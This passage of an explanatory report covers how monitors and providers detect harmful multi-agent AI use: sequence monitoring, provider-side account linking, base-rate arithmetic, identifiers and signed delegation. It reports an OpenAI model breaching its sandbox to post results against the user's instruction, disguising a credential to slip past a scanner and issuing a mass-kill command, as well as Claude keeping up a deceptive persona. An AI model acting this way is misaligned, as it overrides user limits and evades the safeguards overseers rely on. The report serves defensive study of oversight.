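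In these tests, all the parts of a split request went to one agent, but an orchestrator can spread them over several subagents. Pramod and colleagues reason that a monitor watching each subagent separately would then do no better than one reading single messages. They suggest monitoring the orchestrator's record, which contains every request it sends. If the deployer controls all the agents, the monitor can also read their records merged in chronological order. They didn't test either arrangement, but Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that a monitor reading one context at a time caught tasks spread over separate contexts only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

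Longer records don't always help a monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history failed to catch it, but one that kept track of growing suspicion succeeded. The good results from selected quotations also suggest that a monitor can do well without seeing the whole record at once.

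These results look much better than those of Ding and colleagues, whose model still did harm on 79.1% of tasks when it received all the subtasks together. This may be partly because their model was carrying out the work, while a monitor only has to judge it. The tasks also differed, since the requests in the split tasks add up to a harmful goal, while Ding and colleagues used innocent requests in dangerous surroundings. The forged invoice is more like Ding and colleagues' tasks, so the firm shouldn't expect a sequence monitor to catch it.

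The benchmark has other weaknesses. One model wrote all the agents' behaviour, and models rather than people marked where the harm began in the split tasks. When two models labelled the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The main tests also did not include an attacker who knew about the monitor and tried to get around it.

### OpenAI's monitor for long-running models

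In 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one test, its user told it to post results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published the results on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions called for that.

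Another incident shows why checks on single actions weren't enough. A scanner blocked the model when it tried to use a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and said in its comments to the user that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step could look acceptable alone while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

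OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. In a nested system, that alert should go to a person rather than the orchestrator, which may be the source of the problem.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss low in severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One miss was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop. The command failed only because it timed out, and a firm would be unlikely to consider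 a wrong payment minor if it failed for the same reason.

By July 20, OpenAI had restored limited access and seen no serious evasion for several weeks. This result can't be credited to the monitor alone, because OpenAI had also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

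### Volume, privacy, delay and changing instructions

A monitor that rereads the whole record at every message can get expensive. If a task has N messages of ℓ tokens each, reading every message once takes Nℓ tokens, while rereading everything so far at each new message takes

ℓ × N(N + 1) ÷ 2

If the monitor rereads the whole record at every message, it reads about 497,000 tokens over 70 messages of 200 tokens, instead of 14,000. Pramod and colleagues took five samples for each score from most of their models, which also multiplies the monitor's output. But the firm doesn't need a new judgement at every message. If the monitor reads the record only before the three most important actions, it reads at most 42,000 tokens.

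Small models can also do much of the monitoring. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, monitors that read the whole record scored at least 0.90 on split tasks, even with a model of 2 billion parameters. The same model was less reliable on hidden instructions, scoring 0.81 when it judged the agent's actions, compared with 0.98 for a model of 27 billion parameters.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A full record of the accounts assistant would contain employees' messages, suppliers' bank details and anything else on an invoice. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, which helps explain why the text is not recorded by default. Recording tools may also filter or shorten the text, but shortened instructions could be missing the rule a reviewer needs to check.

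The firm can reduce the risk by storing fixed instructions once, keeping full messages only as long as it takes to discover a bad payment, and keeping the fingerprints and permissions for longer. Fingerprints are less safe for account numbers than for long instructions, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and a computer could try them all to find the match. Adding a secret key to the fingerprint calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

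Delay is easier to limit. Comparing fingerprints and intersecting permissions take a tiny fraction of the time a model call takes, and the reading subagents can work without waiting for a sequence monitor. Brown and colleagues ran a quick check on everything and a slower one on the few suspicious cases, which added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. The telephone call will delay a payment to a new account much more than any of the software will.

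The approved-version check is harder to apply when an orchestrator writes new instructions on every run, because there is no earlier version to compare them with. Approving the orchestrator's own prompt is a poor substitute, and a model that checked each new set of instructions against the firm's policy would be prone to the same errors as other checking models.

It is more reliable for code to add the firm's fixed rules and check them by fingerprint, while the orchestrator writes only the task. For a research subagent, the task may be several paragraphs that nobody could approve in advance. The transfer subagent needs little more than a payee, an amount, an account number and a reason, and code can check the first three against the firm's records.

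## What a model provider can detect from its own side

A call tree helps only if the deployer records it honestly. The criminal who forged the invoice may also run a nested system, with one model copying the style of a supplier's letters, another filling in invoices and a third writing polite reminders. That criminal won't keep records for an investigator, and a careless deployer may keep none. Any record of the calls would then have to come from the provider.

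### What reaches the provider

The provider receives the text of every call on its service, including the system instructions, the tools and any history that the outer layer resends. It also knows each call's account, arrival time and network address. If the deployer uses hosted subagents, the provider runs the orchestration too and has the call tree on its own servers. A hostile deployer can keep the call tree off those servers by running the orchestrator elsewhere.

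Some calls also carry an identifier for the end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends computing one from the user's email address or internal ID and attaching it to each request, so that OpenAI can block one misbehaving user instead of a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. Identifiers are optional, and they don't carry over between sessions or between OpenAI's programming interfaces. In a nested system, the deployer's code has to attach the same identifier to every subagent's call, or the provider can't tell whose request led to the payment.

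| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a hostile deployer can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of each call | Openly harmful requests and repeated instructions | Divide the task so that each call looks ordinary |
| Account and payment details | Which calls have the same owner | Open many accounts or use someone else's |
| Timing and network address | Automation, and accounts that operate together | Send the calls through an intermediary |
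| End-user identifier | Which user a request came from | Leave it out or make it up |

The text can also mislead, because the outer layer writes the history it resends. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), new accounts using Claude Fable 5.1 can't alter the system instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a multi-turn conversation. Anthropic introduced the restriction to stop people from extracting that reasoning, but it should also make the history more reliable. An outer layer can still start a new conversation with a different history.

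### What stays out of view

The outer program determines what each call is for, but the provider never receives that program. In April 2026, an app studio in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that the personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The system instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money or that the whole service was deceptive.

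Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway. The studio had also told Claude never to reveal that it was automated, although a harmless role-play app might give the same instruction. The failure was partly one of detection, because some of the evidence was in the calls.

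The studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for its paid human workers and to make profile pictures, so each provider could see only part of the operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a group used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for another company's video model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had queried an outside chatbot during training. The chatbot's operator may have had no way to tell that the question came from a training run.

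A model running on the deployer's own computer leaves no record with any provider. An outer layer can therefore send routine work to a well-guarded commercial model and the incriminating part to a local open-weight model. Anthropic investigated a platform for life-science researchers that did something similar. It sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, while Claude continued to help edit the resulting research documents. So a fall in blocked requests can mean either that a customer has stopped misusing a service or that it has learnt which requests to send elsewhere.

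The provider also has little evidence of what happens to the output. An invoice template may go to a real customer or to a victim. Operators sometimes supply this information, as when the people behind a Russian influence campaign used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their work. But OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators had also asked the model to find events they could take credit for but had no part in.

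### Linking calls that arrive separately

Each call is independent, so the provider has to work out which calls belong together. It can first group them by account, and by end-user identifier if there is one. Within an account, a call that resends the transcript begins with the same text as the previous call, so software can join the turns of a conversation.

A subagent starts with an empty context, which breaks that chain. But its task message usually appears earlier, in the orchestrator's output. If both models run on the same service, the provider could match the two passages and reconstruct part of the call tree. Matching is harder if the outer program rewords the message, and impossible if the orchestrator runs elsewhere.

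A provider can also link accounts that send similar text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request seems harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and AI companies object when competitors do it covertly and on a large scale.

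Linking is powerful because one detected account can expose the rest. Suppose a provider has only a 1% chance of noticing each account in a network of 300. If the chances are independent, it will notice at least one about 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A provider that links accounts by their prompts or network addresses can wrongly connect many unrelated users. Hundreds of firms may copy the same system instructions from a public guide, and a university may send all its students' requests through one network address. A shared prompt is therefore a good reason to investigate the accounts that use it, but weak grounds for banning them all.

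The linked calls may contain far more text than anyone can read. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic dealt with this when it first let Claude operate computers:

1. A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, including what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and describes the overall pattern.
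3. It assigns the pattern to a level of harm and cites the interactions that best illustrate it.
4. A person reads the reports that look most serious, then checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.
5. If the person confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

One example is a request to click a button on a website, which could be part of a software test or of a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference shows up in the pattern over many requests, so a filter that scores each request separately would miss it. The monitor can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, and it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way.

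Human raters judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the overall reports harder to evaluate. Their reviewers read a user's original interactions only after agreeing that the report looked suspicious, so they would have caught false alarms more readily than abuse that the reports missed. The method also usually covers one user at a time. If an operation divides its work among thousands of accounts, the provider has to link the accounts before summarising them, or it may get thousands of harmless-looking reports.

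Investigators often work outwards from a single flagged call. Anthropic discovered the life-science platform after a filter blocked one grant application about making a virus more dangerous. The platform served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which investigators started with AI-written social media posts and found a fake think tank whose website was full of copied academic work. Per-call classifiers therefore remain useful even when they can't assess the whole task.

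Providers are also starting to treat how calls fit together as evidence. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. But it chose accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, which may have favoured elaborate operations. Many honest deployers also use orchestrators, so orchestration alone would be a very weak reason to suspect an account.

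Knowing that accounts belong together doesn't establish who controls them. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, under way by early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed parts of it to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. A provider may withhold evidence to protect its detection methods, for instance, but outsiders then can't check its conclusion.

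### Why most first alerts are wrong

Abuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That gives

1,000 × 0.9 = 900 correct alerts

9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999 false alerts

and the share of alerts that are correct is

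900 ÷ (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%

A provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 11 innocent customers for each abuser.

A second stage can examine each flagged account's history. Suppose a model examines it first and keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones. Suppose people then review the remaining alerts and confirm 95% of the correct ones and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Abusive accounts remaining | Innocent accounts remaining | Correct share |
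|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Model reviews the history | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| A person reviews the rest | 770 | 10 | 99% |

At ten minutes per account, people would need about 1,800 hours to review all the first detector's alerts, and about 220 hours after the model filtered them. But the provider would then miss 230 abusive accounts instead of 100. More review can't find the accounts that the first detector never flagged.

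The second stage's false-positive rate may be much higher than the 5% in this example if that figure was measured on ordinary accounts. The innocent accounts that reach the second stage are the ones that most resemble abuse, such as those of security researchers. The provider therefore has to measure the rate on the first stage's actual false alarms.

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. OpenAI can delay a suspicious user's answer while it runs more checks, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Blocking an end user's identifier is much more serious because OpenAI currently can't reverse it, and the company does so only when it is highly certain of a violation. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email, and usually has seven days before it loses access to the model. The notice period is fair to a careless deployer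 with one bad user, but it also gives a hostile deployer a week to move elsewhere.

OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. That figure doesn't measure how many innocent customers lost access or how many networks OpenAI missed. Published case studies are also limited to operations the provider found, and Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable rather than typical.

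### Retention limits, resellers and stolen keys

A provider can link calls made weeks apart only if it keeps some record of them. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the content of a customer's calls after answering them. A law firm or hospital may have good reason to insist on this. A filter can still check each call as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious in June can't go back and read what the account sent in May.

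The life-science platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention, and within weeks the developers were working from new subscriptions under new identities.

As a compromise, the provider could delete the text but keep a classifier's score, the time of each call and a fingerprint of the system instructions. This would let it notice the same instructions on 500 accounts, unless the deployer changed a word for each account. A customer's contract may not allow even this much.

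Resellers and other intermediaries create the opposite problem by making many people appear as one user. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used it to write a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. A summary of that account would have mixed the customers' work together, and a ban would have cut them all off.

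Legitimate intermediaries can pass on more information. Vercel's gateway, which gives developers access to many models, has an option to forward an end-user identifier to OpenAI, described in Vercel's *Safety identifiers*. This helps only if the developer supplies an identifier and the developer, the gateway and any reseller in between all handle it correctly.

Misuse of a stolen key is harder to detect, because the calls appear to come from an honest customer. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider may notice a sudden change in how the key is used, but an honest firm's usage could change in a similar way when it introduces an orchestrator.

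An intermediary can pass off another company's model as its own. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the answers to people who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. If so, those users were unaware of an extra outer layer. They could not have chosen Anthropic as their provider, read its privacy terms or known which company's filters applied.

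### Identifiers for agents and signed delegation

An agent identifier is a code that an agent presents to the services it uses, and that can be traced to someone responsible for the agent. It is mainly useful for connecting calls to the provider's model with what happens afterwards. If a bank discovered that an agent had sent a fraudulent payment, it could report the identifier to the provider, which could then find the calls behind the payment. At present, the provider has the text of those calls but may not know about the payment, and the bank may not know that the text exists.

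An agent's identifier is easy to copy unless the agent must also prove it holds a secret key. Even then, a criminal can register a new agent after each fraud or steal an honest firm's key. Hostile deployers would probably have no reason to identify their agents unless services refused unidentified ones, and services may struggle to do that because a browser agent can look much like a person.

Signed delegation records what someone authorised. In the accounts assistant, it could work as follows:

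1. The employee's device signs a statement allowing a payment of up to $900 to a named supplier by Friday.
2. The orchestrator adds its own signed statement, which passes the task to the transfer subagent without raising the limit.
3. Before paying, the bank or payment function checks both signatures and confirms that the payment is within every limit.

The transfer subagent would no longer have to rely on the orchestrator's claim that the employee approved the payment. The check would fail if the amount had changed or the approval had expired. This improves on an ordinary log because the deployer can't alter the employee's statement later without invalidating the signature.

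A valid signature can authorize a bad decision. The employee who believed the forged invoice would have signed for the payment, and if the signed statement had included the account number, it would have been the forger's. A hostile deployer can also sign its own orders. Signed delegation therefore protects an honest user from a careless or dishonest outer layer much better than it protects strangers from a dishonest user.

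### Verified customers for sensitive capabilities

Providers can require proof of identity before offering the capabilities most likely to cause serious harm. Anthropic already makes organisations apply for Mythos, and OpenAI has a special access programme for less restricted work in the life sciences. Anthropic can also demand identification when an account shows signs of resale or of operating from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't comply.

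Anthropic argues that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Its cases support part of this argument. Much of the research it investigated could lead to medicines or to weapons, and it was often impossible to tell which from the text alone. Verifying users may not resolve this either. The people involved were working scientists, some at credible institutions, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Knowing a user's institution lets the provider ask questions and hold someone responsible, but it doesn't guarantee how the institution will use the model's answers.

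How well verification works also depends on the least protected service that offers a similar capability. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those less protected. A determined deployer can likewise switch to a less protected model when one provider tightens its checks.

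### Sharing findings between providers

Because operations use several companies' models, a provider that finds one part of an operation can help others find the rest. Anthropic gave details of the dating network to the companies whose models the network had used for other tasks. OpenAI also shares technical signs of distillation campaigns with other providers, according to Asianet Newsable.

Governments can gather evidence from several companies too. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies said in a warning that six Chinese companies had made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

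Sharing between providers works best for evidence that stays the same across services, such as a web domain, a payment card or a network address. It works less well for a task that was split up, because the provider that handled the harmless part may not know it has anything to share. Sharing also can't recover the part that ran on a private computer.

### Privacy and competition objections

All of these measures give someone a more complete record of what people do. If every agent used the same permanent identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and track the agent's owner. A safer design would use a different identifier for each service and let only the issuer connect them, perhaps after a formal complaint. This would slow some investigations, and people would have to trust the issuer.

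OpenAI's end-user identifiers raise a smaller version of the same problem. Unless the app adds a secret key, someone could match them to a list of email addresses, as with fingerprints of account numbers. If two apps use the same calculation, the provider can also recognise a person who uses both. A different key for each app prevents this, but also stops the provider from recognising an abuser who moves between apps.

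Investigators may read material from people who never agreed to deal with them. Anthropic found surveillance records about a particular person and a company's live login credentials in traffic it attributes to Moonshot, and it published a general description of both. The disclosures served a public purpose, but the people who entered the data thought they were using another company's service.

The competition objection is strongest for shared lists of banned customers. If other providers copy one provider's mistake, a small firm could lose access to every leading model at once. In the base-rate example, sharing the first alerts would spread 9,999 false accusations, while sharing only the reviewed cases would spread about ten. Providers should at least share the evidence along with the verdict, each make their own decision, and give customers a way to appeal.

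Verification is also easier for a large company with lawyers than for a start-up or an independent researcher. Providers sell their own applications too, so a system that shows them how every customer's agents work could reveal their competitors' plans. This conflict of interest is especially clear in distillation cases, because the same investigation can both prevent dangerous copying and protect the provider's market. An outside body could hear appeals and check samples of the evidence, but it would need access to some of the same private records.
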